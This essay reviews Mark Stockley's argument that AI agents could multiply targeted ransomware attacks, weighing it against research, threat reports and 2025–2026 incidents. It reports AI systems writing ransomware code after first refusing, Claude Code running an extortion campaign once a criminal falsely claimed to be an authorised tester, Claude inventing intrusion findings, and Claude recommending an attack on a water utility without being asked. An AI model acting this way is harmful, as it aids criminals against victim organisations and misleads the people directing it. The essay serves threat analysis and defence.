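# Mark Stockley's warnings about AI agents and ransomware

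## Mark Stockley, targeted ransomware and his early tests of ChatGPT

Mark Stockley is a cybersecurity writer and speaker at Malwarebytes, which sells protection against malicious software. Since January 2025 he has argued that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the number of ransomware attacks on businesses, because it could do work that criminals now need skilled people to do. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. The word also refers to the extortion business built on it.

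Stockley is a cybersecurity evangelist, a job that consists largely of explaining threats to people outside the trade. According to his author page at Security Boulevard, which collects the work of security bloggers, he has produced research, articles, podcasts and webinars for several security brands. He was also a key figure at two news sites, Malwarebytes Labs and Naked Security, the latter of which belonged to the security company Sophos. He presents a weekly podcast called The AI Fix. Graham Cluley, who has worked in computer security since the early 1990s, co-hosted it up to episode 85. Since then, Stockley has presented it with guests, according to the show notes.

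ThreatDown, the business unit of Malwarebytes, publishes most of Stockley's work on ransomware. It sells managed detection and response, a service in which outside analysts watch a customer's computers around the clock and act on alerts. The company therefore has something to gain from the threat he describes, and ThreatDown's guide for businesses, *Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2025), ends with a list of its own products. This is a good reason to look for support from outside the company, though it is not evidence against his argument.

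### How a targeted ransomware attack runs

For years, criminals sent out most ransomware in bulk. They emailed it to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people and asked each victim for perhaps a few hundred dollars, as Sophos explained in its research on a ransomware family called SamSam. Some malicious programs, such as WannaCry, copied themselves from machine to machine without anyone directing them. Attacks like these take little extra work per victim because the program does the same thing to every computer it reaches.

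SamSam ransomware, which first appeared in December 2015, could not spread by itself. Sophos found that a skilled person or team broke into one organisation's network, studied it and then launched the malware by hand, at night in the victim's time zone. There was only about one attack a day, but the demands rose to around $50,000 and the total takings to nearly $6 million. Naked Security's *Targeted ransomware attacks* described this approach as a return to old-school manual hacking.

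Stockley says ransomware criminals generally shifted from attacking single computers to attacking whole organisations in 2017 and 2018. These attacks on organisations are known as big game ransomware or targeted ransomware. In a September 2025 episode of the Smashing Security podcast, *How hackers turned AI into their new henchman*, he recalled that demands of about $300 were not unusual in 2017, when the target was a single computer. Criminals then realised that they could bring a whole business to a halt and set the ransom accordingly. He put the average payment in the second quarter of 2025 at $1.13 million, citing Coveware, a firm that tracks ransom payments. A few very large payments can raise such an average considerably.

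The attack chain is the sequence of stages from choosing a target to collecting a ransom. In Stockley's account it runs roughly like this:

1. **Choosing a target.** The gang looks for an organisation it can break into and researches how much money the victim has.
2. **Getting in.** The gang breaks into the network itself or pays an access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others.
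3. **Exploring.** Someone works out which computers are on the network, which of them matter and where the valuable data sits.
4. **Stealing.** The attackers copy data out, which lets them threaten to publish it if the victim refuses to pay.
5. **Encrypting.** They put ransomware on as many computers as they can.
6. **Negotiating.** They bargain over the price, and a larger victim usually means longer bargaining.

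Some of these stages take more skill than others. Sophos' *The realities of ransomware* notes that the first breach may be automatic and opportunistic, but that a person often takes over once the attackers have a foothold. If one approach fails, that person tries another. Security specialists call this a hands-on-keyboard attack, in which a human operator works inside the victim's network and decides each step. Every network is different, so the attackers have to work out how to explore, steal and encrypt afresh each time. Negotiation takes a different skill, and gangs may have specialists for it.

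Stockley said the whole process, including the research before the attack and the negotiation after it, can take months. Lee Wei, a senior vice-president at Malwarebytes, said in the company's 2025 press release *Agentic AI Will Revolutionize Cybercrime in 2025* that the full attack cycle had shrunk from weeks to hours and sometimes minutes. The two may be counting different stages.

The malicious program itself plays a small part. According to ThreatDown's *The Dawn of Machine-Scale Cybercrime* (2026), hands-on-keyboard operations dominated attacks on businesses in 2025, and the intruders used stolen credentials and ordinary administrative tools, with little or no traditional malware. One of the company's analysts said in its *2026 State of Malware* (2026): "I haven't seen a malware infection case for 5 months." If that experience is typical, a tool that only writes malware is of little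 use to an established gang.

### Generative AI and AI agents

Stockley's argument depends on the difference between generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI produces text, code, images or sound on request and leaves the user to act on them. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using software tools, with little human direction. On Smashing Security, Stockley summarized the difference by saying that generative AI "makes stuff" and agents "do stuff". He gave ChatGPT in its familiar form as an example of generative AI. His examples of agents were Deep Research, ChatGPT's agent mode and Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on a computer.

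In *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*, a Fortune article that quotes Stockley, Vasquez (2025) pointed out that a text generator can write a more convincing fraudulent email than a beginner could. The beginner still has to know how to turn a victim's click into steady income, which is harder. An agent might help with that, first by advising and later by doing the work.

The boundary between generative AI and AI agents is not sharp. In its 2025 guide, ThreatDown traced agents to the "reasoning" models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, which were also generative AI. Much the same model can be a chatbot or an agent, depending on the tools and freedom its user gives it. The guide also describes swarms, in which several specialised agents divide a task, and cites research at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in which such a team did better than a single agent.

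### The two tests of 2023

Stockley's first writing on AI and ransomware was about generative AI, and it was sceptical. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the cybersecurity press speculated for months that it had changed cybercrime forever. He later mocked this speculation as a "tsunami of bloviation" and said that cybercrime did not appear to have changed at all. In March 2023, tired of reading claims without evidence, he tried ChatGPT himself.

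Stockley wanted to know whether ChatGPT's safeguards would stop him from producing ransomware and, if they failed, whether the result would be any good. He had never written ransomware and could not program in C, the language most commonly used for it, so he could reasonably stand in for the unskilled newcomers described in press coverage. He wrote in ThreatDown's *ChatGPT happy to write ransomware, just really bad at it* that ChatGPT refused a direct request but then supplied code for ransomware's main functions, including encrypting files, deleting the originals and leaving a ransom note.

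The code was terrible. Many answers broke off too early for the program to run. ChatGPT switched between C and Python without being asked, and it dropped earlier features as it added new ones. When Stockley put all his requirements into a single request, he got no answer, however often he tried. He concluded that a novice could not fix such code, and that anyone who could might as well write the program from scratch. Criminals did not need it anyway, because several competing strains of finished ransomware were already available.

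He repeated the test on 30 November 2023, ChatGPT's first anniversary, with the newer GPT-4 model. He asked for much the same program, again in C, and described each feature in one line. This time ChatGPT produced the code within minutes and kept to one language. The code would not compile into a working program at first, so Stockley passed on each error message, and ChatGPT explained the problem and suggested corrections until one worked. He estimated that the process took an hour or two, when it could have taken days without ChatGPT. The finished program encrypted the files in two directories and left ransom notes. Stockley had deliberately made the request for a note blatant, since no legitimate software leaves one, but ChatGPT did not object.

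In ThreatDown's *Will ChatGPT write ransomware?* Stockley said he had changed his mind. He still thought there were easier ways to get ransomware, but his other reason for not worrying in March no longer held. The code was now good enough for a non-programmer to use, so ChatGPT could "lower the bar for entry into cybercrime". He thought it was probably more useful to an absolute beginner than to established gangs.

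These demonstrations by one man, with one conversation each time, support only the fairly narrow conclusion that a determined amateur could get a basic program out of GPT-4, and that the model had improved a great deal in eight months. He did not try the program on a defended network, so the demonstrations do not show that it would have worked against one.

TechTalks' *Can ChatGPT write malware?* repeated the experiment and also obtained code that encrypted files, but doubted that a non-programmer could produce reliable software this way. For example, an unusually long file name might crash the program, and someone who does not understand C would not know to ask about it. Deploying ransomware also means getting it into a network, hiding it from security software and adapting the attack to the systems there, which GPT-4 could not do without knowledgeable instructions. Stockley had similarly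 said that attacks rely on infrastructure, tools, procedures and an economy of criminal relationships. His program only handled encryption, so an amateur would have had no way to get far enough into an attack to use it, and a gang that could get that far would already have had better ransomware.

### Why Malwarebytes judged AI's effect in 2024 to be limited

The company's assessment was still restrained a year later. Its summary of ThreatDown's *State of Malware Report 2025* (2025) called AI's impact in 2024 "limited" because generative AI mostly made existing attacks more efficient and seldom gave criminals new abilities. Known ransomware attacks nevertheless rose by 13% that year, so ransomware was growing without much help from AI.

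The evidence in the company's 2025 guide fits this verdict for malware. HP researchers had found a campaign with obvious signs of AI-written code, but ThreatDown described it as otherwise unremarkable. OpenAI had reported in October 2024 that three groups used ChatGPT to research targets and to write and debug malware, though it judged that they gained only limited, incremental capabilities. Such evidence is thin, partly because nobody can reliably tell AI-written code from human work, so criminals may have used AI more than the evidence shows.

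In January 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video meeting with AI-generated fakes of the company's executives. The guide credits generative AI with "entirely new possibilities" in this kind of deception, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that it merely improved efficiency. That claim fits ransomware better than fraud, because the ransomware operator inside the network still had to do the work.

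### The later texts and who wrote them

Stockley turned from generative AI to agents in an essay dated 7 January, Security Boulevard's *Beware the Rise of the Autonomous Cyber Attacker* (2025), which is the clearest early statement of his view under his own name. Malwarebytes released the 2025 *State of Malware* report on 4 February as a company publication. The press release quotes Wei and the chief executive, Marcin Kleczynski, but not Stockley. That September, however, Stockley said on Smashing Security that he had written the report for ThreatDown in January. His interview with Vasquez appeared on 18 February.

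The guide followed in May 2025, with no named author. Its press release, Malwarebytes' *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges as Hackers Embrace Generative and Autonomous AI* (2025), again quotes Kleczynski. Stockley recommended the guide to Smashing Security's listeners but did not say that he had written it. The guide does draw on his work, since it cites the 2023 ransomware test, which it credits to "ThreatDown researchers" and TechTalks credits to Stockley.

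Stockley gave his fullest spoken account in the Smashing Security episode of 4 September 2025, whose automatic transcript sometimes attributes one speaker's words to another. He discussed a criminal who had used Claude Code to extort money from several organisations, and said the tool was improving every step of the attack but not yet running all of it.

His own podcast, *The AI Fix*, is less helpful on this question. In *The AI Fix #67*, Cluley listed criminals' use of Claude Code among the episode's subjects but didn't attribute any opinion on it to Stockley. The notes to episode 78 include a complaint that Anthropic had offered little evidence for its report of an AI-run espionage campaign. The notes are unsigned and the show had two hosts at the time, so the complaint may not be his.

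Both 2026 reports are company publications. ThreatDown (2026) released *State of Malware* on 3 February, and Stockley presented the accompanying webinar with Shawn K. Dorsey. In July the company published *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a 22-page report with the same title as its 2025 guide. It promoted the report with the warning that organisations had six months to prepare.

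## Why AI agents could multiply targeted ransomware attacks

Stockley's tests of ChatGPT in 2023 covered only the writing of a ransomware program, which is a small part of an attack. His argument about AI agents concerns the rest of the work. He made it in an essay and two interviews between January and April 2025, and it has four steps:

1. Big game attacks need skilled people, who are scarce. Stockley told Vasquez that criminals have "scaling problems that currently hold them back".
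2. Agents can do some of this work. In April 2025 he told MIT Technology Review that a gang able to hand the choice of targets to an agent could scale up ransomware in a way that was not yet possible.
3. A gang can pay to repeat an attack that has worked once. In the same interview he said that if he could reproduce an attack once, doing it a hundred times would only be a matter of money.
4. Gangs could therefore attack many organisations at the same time. In his January essay for Security Boulevard he wrote that well-funded criminals "will use AI agents to simultaneously infect multiple targets with ransomware".

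Stockley told Vasquez that big game attacks could then become "an everyday norm". In the essay, he wrote that autonomous attacks would probably begin as academic exercises or with well-resourced agencies, and reach criminals as the technology became cheaper and easier to use. According to ThreatDown's *2025 Guide to Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2025), criminals would first use agents for the simpler jobs of looking for vulnerable targets and working out how to breach them. Later, agents would take on the attacks that need the most human labour, including big game ransomware.

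This argument only requires agents to do what skilled criminals already do, but for less money.

### The shortage of skilled attackers

ThreatDown put a rough number on the labour limit in *AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, saying that the dozens of active ransomware groups had rarely managed more than a few hundred attacks a month between them. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) gives a similar, independent count for the period in which Stockley was writing, with an average of about 420 victims a month in the middle of 2024 and about 535 a year later. Such counts are rough because they usually come from the websites on which gangs name their victims. Victims do not confirm the posts, and gangs often remove those who pay.

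The monthly total has since risen above "a few hundred". Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reported an average of 707 a month in early 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported 2,830 victims for the third quarter, or about 940 a month.

Most of the growth over the past year came from an increase in the number of gangs. Hinton (2026) reported in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims and 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026. Each group averaged about eight victims a month, compared with about seven a year earlier, when there were 76 groups. The number of groups therefore rose by almost half, while the number of victims per group rose by about a fifth. The two busiest gangs claimed about a quarter of the 2026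 total, and the other 110 averaged about six victims a month.

Low output per gang fits a labour shortage, but gangs could also lack networks they can get into or victims who will pay. The effect of police operations is better evidence of a labour shortage. Check Point Research found that takedowns mostly hit a gang's administrators and infrastructure, not the affiliates who carry out the intrusions. The affiliates typically move to another gang, so total attacks hardly fall. They are evidently harder to replace than a gang's name and software.

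Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) also supports the idea that labour is expensive. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, calls putting ransomware on a victim's computers "costly, labor-intensive" work. Some gangs now skip this step and only steal data.

The main exception is a gang called CL0P. It buys a previously unknown flaw in a widely used business product, steals data from as many of the product's users as it can before anyone notices, and then extorts each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) counts five such campaigns and notes that the whole attack often takes place outside the victim's network. One campaign added about 390 victims to Check Point Research's figures for early 2025. The labour limit therefore applies much less to bulk theft than to attacks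 in which someone has to work through each victim's network.

Stockley also told Vasquez that the limit depends on the number of skilled hackers compared with the number of skilled people working to stop them. Agents can add to both sides, and he recommended that businesses eventually invest in security agents of their own. His argument therefore holds only if attackers gain more from agents than defenders do, at least for a while.

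### Research on AI attackers in 2024 and 2025

When Stockley made his argument, the evidence that agents could do a hacker's work came mainly from laboratories. ThreatDown's guide cited AutoAttacker, an agent that Jiacen Xu and colleagues described in 2024. It could carry out tactics that ransomware gangs use. ThreatDown quoted its creators' speculation that agents might turn such attacks from "rare, expert-led events" into "frequent, automated operations", and made a similar forecast itself.

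Stockley's essay, like the guide, drew on University of Illinois research by Richard Fang and colleagues into teams of agents. A planner and a manager directed several specialists, each of which dealt with one kind of software flaw. Together, the agents exploited flaws they had no prior knowledge of. Within months, according to ThreatDown, Google's agent Big Sleep became the first AI to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in a popular program.

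Each of these projects covered part of an attack, and agents still failed more often than not. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the same university, helped build a benchmark of real software flaws. Agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws with no prior information about them, and up to 25% with a short description. No gang would have replaced a good operator with an agent like that, but it might still have been useful for trying many targets, since one failed attempt matters little to a criminal who has plenty of others.

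### The AI Security Institute's test of December 2026

Those success rates are now out of date. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but this time it planted none and followed many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run without human help.

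GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulations. No model had completed an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

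This is strong evidence for the part of Stockley's argument that was easiest to doubt in 2025. Exploring an unfamiliar network and trying something else when an approach fails used to require a person.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. This matters fairly little for ransomware, because many gangs buy initial access from brokers and start from a similar position.

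The lack of human defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them, so the result does not show whether the model would have gone unnoticed for 15 hours. Analysts on duty around the clock might well have stopped it. The simulation is closer to a business with nobody watching at night, although its network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

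The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets anyone who wants broader access for security work. Criminals would have to get around these protections or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025, open-weight models lagged the best models by six to ten months in the institute's internal cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but said this did not show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability. If the 2025 lag holds, criminals could have a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027.

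The institute supplied the target, so the test did not cover choosing victims, which is where Stockley thought scaling could start. Choosing victims is mostly research of a kind agents already do for legitimate users, so it is probably one of the easier parts of an attack to hand over to them.

### What it would cost to repeat an attack

Some rough figures illustrate Stockley's point about money. At the median of $168 each, a hundred runs like those in the institute's test would cost about $16,800, while the median ransom payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000.

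Real attacks would fail much more often. If only one run in a hundred succeeded and only one in five of those victims paid, a gang would need 500 runs for each ransom. Those runs would cost about $84,000, still far below the median payment. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the price of access, the gang's other expenses and the higher cost of working through a larger network. But it suggests that the price of computing would not be the main obstacle.

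Human time is a tighter limit. As a second illustration, suppose that agents take over a share *f* of the human hours in an attack. People still have to supply the remaining share, 1 − *f*, so the same staff can increase their output by at most

1 / (1 − *f*) times.

If an attack takes 200 human hours and agents take over 90% of them, people still have to put in 20 hours. A gang can then carry out ten attacks with the labour that one used to take. To carry out a hundred, it would have to automate 99% of the hours, leaving only two per attack. The hundredfold increase Stockley describes therefore needs almost complete automation as well as cheap computing.

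The formula gives an upper limit because people also have to supervise the agents. ThreatDown acknowledged that agents still made mistakes that operators had to correct, such as reporting stolen credentials that didn't work, though it expected the problem to shrink quickly. If supervision took 5% of the original hours, the tenfold increase would fall to less than sevenfold. The company also cited an espionage campaign in which AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical operations, but that figure doesn't measure working time, and the decisions left to people may have taken much more than a tenth of their time.

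The limit applies only to a fixed number of people. Agents could also bring in newcomers, and ThreatDown argues that inexperienced groups can now attempt large operations with AI support. The total number of attacks could then rise faster than the number carried out by any one gang.

A ransomware gang that claims six or eight victims a month, in attacks that can take weeks or months, must already be working on several at once. AI agents would increase that number. ThreatDown's guide exaggerates the current limit when it describes future gangs as "no longer restricted to attacking one target at a time".

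### Limits on ransom income

A ransomware gang earns nothing from a break-in until somebody pays, and some of the work of getting paid stays the same however easy break-ins become. For example, gangs have to bargain with each victim. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recalls a small case from January 2020 in which the criminals disappeared for several weeks, then returned and said that a virus had made the whole team ill and that some members were still too sick to continue. Coveware took this for an excuse, but later thought the team might well have had an early case of COVID-19. A gang with a hundred victims at once would need many more negotiators, but much of the bargaining takes place in writing, so agents could plausibly take over a good deal of it.

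Other work is harder to hand over to AI agents. The Silent Ransom Group, which extracted some of the largest payments of spring 2026, telephoned employees of law firms and sent people into their offices posing as IT staff. Gangs also have to turn their cryptocurrency ransoms into money they can spend without leading the police to them. More victims would mean more money to launder, and an agent that breaks into networks does not help with that.

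Victims have also become less willing to pay. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and to 15% where the criminals had only stolen data. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment. GuidePoint saw a similar decline, according to Hinton. Just under 21% of its negotiation clients paid in the third quarter, only about six of 29, compared with half of them a year earlier. However, the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000.

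More attacks have not reliably brought in more money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while total ransom income barely changed, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

CL0P's campaigns are the closest thing to a test of extortion at scale. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, which probably brought the gang tens of millions of dollars. GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments from CL0P's latest campaign, in which the gang had named about 71 victims by late September 2026. GuidePoint attributes this mainly to the stolen data, mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on victims than customers' personal details would. Coveware's more general explanation is that victims have learned not to trust criminals' promises to delete stolen data.

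That lesson applies less to encryption, which can stop a business from operating. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler, disruptive tactics because income from stolen data has become unpredictable. If they do, agents could be especially useful, since gangs gave up encryption partly because of the labour involved.

When each attempt costs little, a gang can profit even if most victims refuse to pay, so falling payment rates limit gangs' earnings more than the number of attacks. Low costs also make smaller victims worth attacking. GuidePoint expects more frequent losses at organisations once too small or obscure to justify a human attacker's time, and it advises insurers and others to revisit risk models in which the attacker's effort is a limiting factor. Organisations that refuse to pay still bear the cost of the disruption and of any regulatory action over the stolen data.

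## Stockley's forecasts and what happened

Stockley and his company have put dates on several of their claims about AI agents. The most recent, from July 2026, is ThreatDown's estimate that AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could reach criminal marketplaces within six months (Sivesind, 2026, *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*). The table gives each forecast and its status on 5 December 2026.

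| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Malwarebytes | Agents will "further revolutionize" criminal tactics and make attacks more scalable and efficient | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| April 2025, Stockley | Agents could be attacking organisations as soon as 2025 | End of 2025 | Met |
| April 2025, Stockley | Agents will eventually carry out most cyberattacks | None | Not yet due |
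| February 2026, ThreatDown | Fully autonomous ransomware will let individuals and small crews attack several targets at once, on an unprecedented scale | End of 2026 | Missed so far, with less than four weeks left |
| February 2026, ThreatDown | Criminals will embrace exploits that AI discovers | End of 2026 | Partly met |
| July 2026, ThreatDown, via Sivesind | Mythos-class AI could reach criminal marketplaces | January 2027 | Not yet due |

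Stockley made the two April 2025 forecasts himself, in his interview with MIT Technology Review. The company made the others, although he has said he wrote its 2025 report.

### How the company retold its 2025 forecast

Malwarebytes worded the original forecast fairly loosely, writing that agents "will further revolutionize cybercriminal tactics, making attacks more scalable and efficient in 2025". The passage appeared under a heading about AI-powered ransomware, but its examples were better phishing, evading detection and fine-tuning attacks. It included no forecast that an agent would carry out an attack by itself.

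The company's later accounts are more specific. In *AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, ThreatDown recalled predicting that attackers would use agents to launch their "first autonomous cyberattacks" in 2025, and said confirmation had come quickly. The 2026 *State of Malware* report described the same prediction differently, as a forecast that ransomware groups would adopt agents to overcome their limits on scale.

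These versions are closer to Stockley's essay of January 2025 than to the press release. The essay forecast that criminals would use agents to infect several targets at once, but it gave no year. A press release is only a summary, so the difference does not prove that the company rewrote its forecast afterwards. But the difference affects the scoring, because "more scalable and efficient" is a much easier test to pass than "autonomous".

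By July 2026, the claim had become very broad. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) states, "Last year, we said this was coming," and lists three findings as proof: criminal AI tools run on mainstream companies' models, people had downloaded models with their safeguards removed more than 22 million times in 30 days, and an AI developer had held back a model that was too good at finding software flaws. All three are reasons for concern, but none is an attack by an AI agent.

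### The cases of 2025

Agents were very rare among attackers when Stockley spoke to MIT Technology Review in April 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, was running a honeypot, a server made to look vulnerable so that attackers would reveal themselves. Palisade had planted instructions in it that a language model would probably follow and an ordinary bot would ignore. The honeypot had logged 11 million visits, and Palisade had confirmed only two of the visitors as AI agents. This method would have missed any agent that ignored the instructions, but agents would still be a tiny fraction of the traffic even if it had missed many.

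The first major criminal case came four months later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money for not publishing it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The criminal gave the agent written instructions on preferred methods, along with a false story about being an authorised security tester. The agent looked for ways in, explored the victims' networks and decided which data to take. It also studied stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report whether anyone had paid.

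Seventeen organisations in a month is about twice the average for a ransomware gang in GuidePoint's 2026 count. The comparison is rough because gangs do not name every victim, and Anthropic's figure may include organisations that suffered little harm. Still, this is the best evidence from 2025 that an agent can let one criminal attack more organisations. But the criminal encrypted nothing, so the case does not show whether an agent can do the most labour-intensive part of a ransomware attack. The agent also needed much human direction, as Anthropic acknowledged when it compared the case with a later one.

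The later case was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets, built the system that coordinated the agents, and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to keep. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

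In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes overseeing it. At that rate, one person could supervise several intrusions at once. But these times don't include building the system, and the operators also had to check results carefully because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

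ThreatDown made the campaign sound more impressive than Anthropic had. It described a single operator and thousands of requests per second, while Anthropic described a well-resourced group with several operators and a peak rate of "multiple operations per second". The number of operators matters for Stockley's argument because a state-backed team's campaign is poor evidence of what one criminal can do.

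Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's report altogether. ThreatDown acknowledged these doubts but replied that a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that such a system was technically feasible. The paper makes Anthropic's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces for outsiders to check, and could see only what the attackers did with its own product. But it also volunteered the low success rate and the invented results, which a company simply trying to exaggerate the threat would probably have left out.

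The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an independent scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published in February 2026. It took account of Anthropic's figure of 80–90% but concluded that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. AI systems still lost track of long operations, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. The report judged that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft, in which it included ransomware, was limited and probably secondary to other factors. It added that some criminals would probably not have attacked without AI.

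Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, responded that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. He said attackers were already using AI to find and exploit flaws with less expertise. His point about the danger is fair, but it does not show that a forecast of autonomous attacks was right.

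Stockley's own forecast for 2025 came true, since agents were doing much of the work in real attacks by the summer. But he had said only that this could happen, so the forecast was hard to get wrong. The company's forecast partly came true. The GTG-2002 attack was more scalable, but a couple of known campaigns don't amount to a revolution, and ThreatDown itself reported that human intruders still dominated attacks on businesses that year. If the forecast was of the first autonomous attacks, as the company later put it, then it was wrong, because people made important decisions in both campaigns the company cited as confirmation.

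### The cases of 2026

In early 2026 an attacker with no background in industrial control systems used Claude in a campaign against Mexican government organisations. According to ThreatDown, Claude identified the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey without being asked, and recommended attacking it. The attack on the utility failed. The case is somewhat relevant to Stockley's idea that gangs could let agents choose targets, but here a person was already directing the campaign when the agent picked out the system.

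The Jadepuffer attack in July came much closer to autonomous ransomware. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, presented it as the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from end to end. Clark works for the cloud security company Sysdig, which gave the name Jadepuffer to the operator behind the attack. Many later reports use the name for the agent instead.

The agent broke into one server, collected credentials there and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. It decided which databases to destroy, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it worked out a likely cause and had a fix running 31 seconds later. The *International AI Safety Report* had found this kind of recovery lacking five months earlier. Sysdig's main reasons for concluding that no person was at the keyboard included the agent's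 speed and the long explanations of purpose in its code, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.

The attack failed as extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address matched an example used throughout Bitcoin's documentation. It is also a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the operator owned it or the model had reproduced it from its training data. The agent's code included a claim that the deleted data had been backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

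Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions and did not know where the agent got the administrator's login for the database server. The operator may have supplied it. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) summarises NCC Group's account, in which people chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and deployed the agent. NCC Group also thought the attack might have been a proof of concept. The agent returned 17 days later with ransomware designed to encrypt AI models and training data, and got it running after a first attempt failed.

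Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the operator looked like an amateur who had released an agent without making sure that anyone could pay or recover the data. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Walton as warning that talk of autonomous AI can obscure the person responsible. Sysdig's evidence does not fully support Walton's remark that the operator had given no Bitcoin address of their own. But if the operator was an amateur, the case supports part of Stockley's argument, because someone who could not run a ransomware attack properly still destroyed a production database.

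The next case came in September 2026, when an affiliate of 3AM, an established ransomware gang, broke into a UK school's network and then connected it to other schools' networks to reach them too. Baciu called the attack a hybrid of human and AI work in *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis that the security company Bitdefender published in November.

The evidence is mostly in the timing. The attacker retried failed commands nine times, taking between 40 and 101 seconds each time, whether the change was a small correction or a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu suggested that a person was choosing each next step while a language model handled the retries, but called part of this an interpretation. Bitdefender never gained access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify a model or rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot.

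If Bitdefender is right, 3AM's affiliate used AI for the tedious work and made the decisions themselves. This saves some labour, but far less than needed for the hundredfold increase Stockley described. It may be more typical of how gangs adopt agents than Jadepuffer is, because an experienced criminal has little reason to trust an agent with the whole attack while agents still lose encryption keys.

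### ARTEX and attacks on many targets

ARTEX is the strongest evidence so far that agents are helping criminals attack on a larger scale. Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, released it in August 2026 as a free tool for testing network security. A user describes a goal in words, and agents turn it into commands and carry them out. Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and removed the original in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

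On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX against organisations in many industries, with little human involvement once the objectives were set. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Amazon's investigators found that the tool let smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not previously manage, which is very nearly what Stockley had forecast.

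One group used ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then used that access to run agents that looked for more to steal. Computing costs, already small in the estimates above, fall almost to nothing for such a group.

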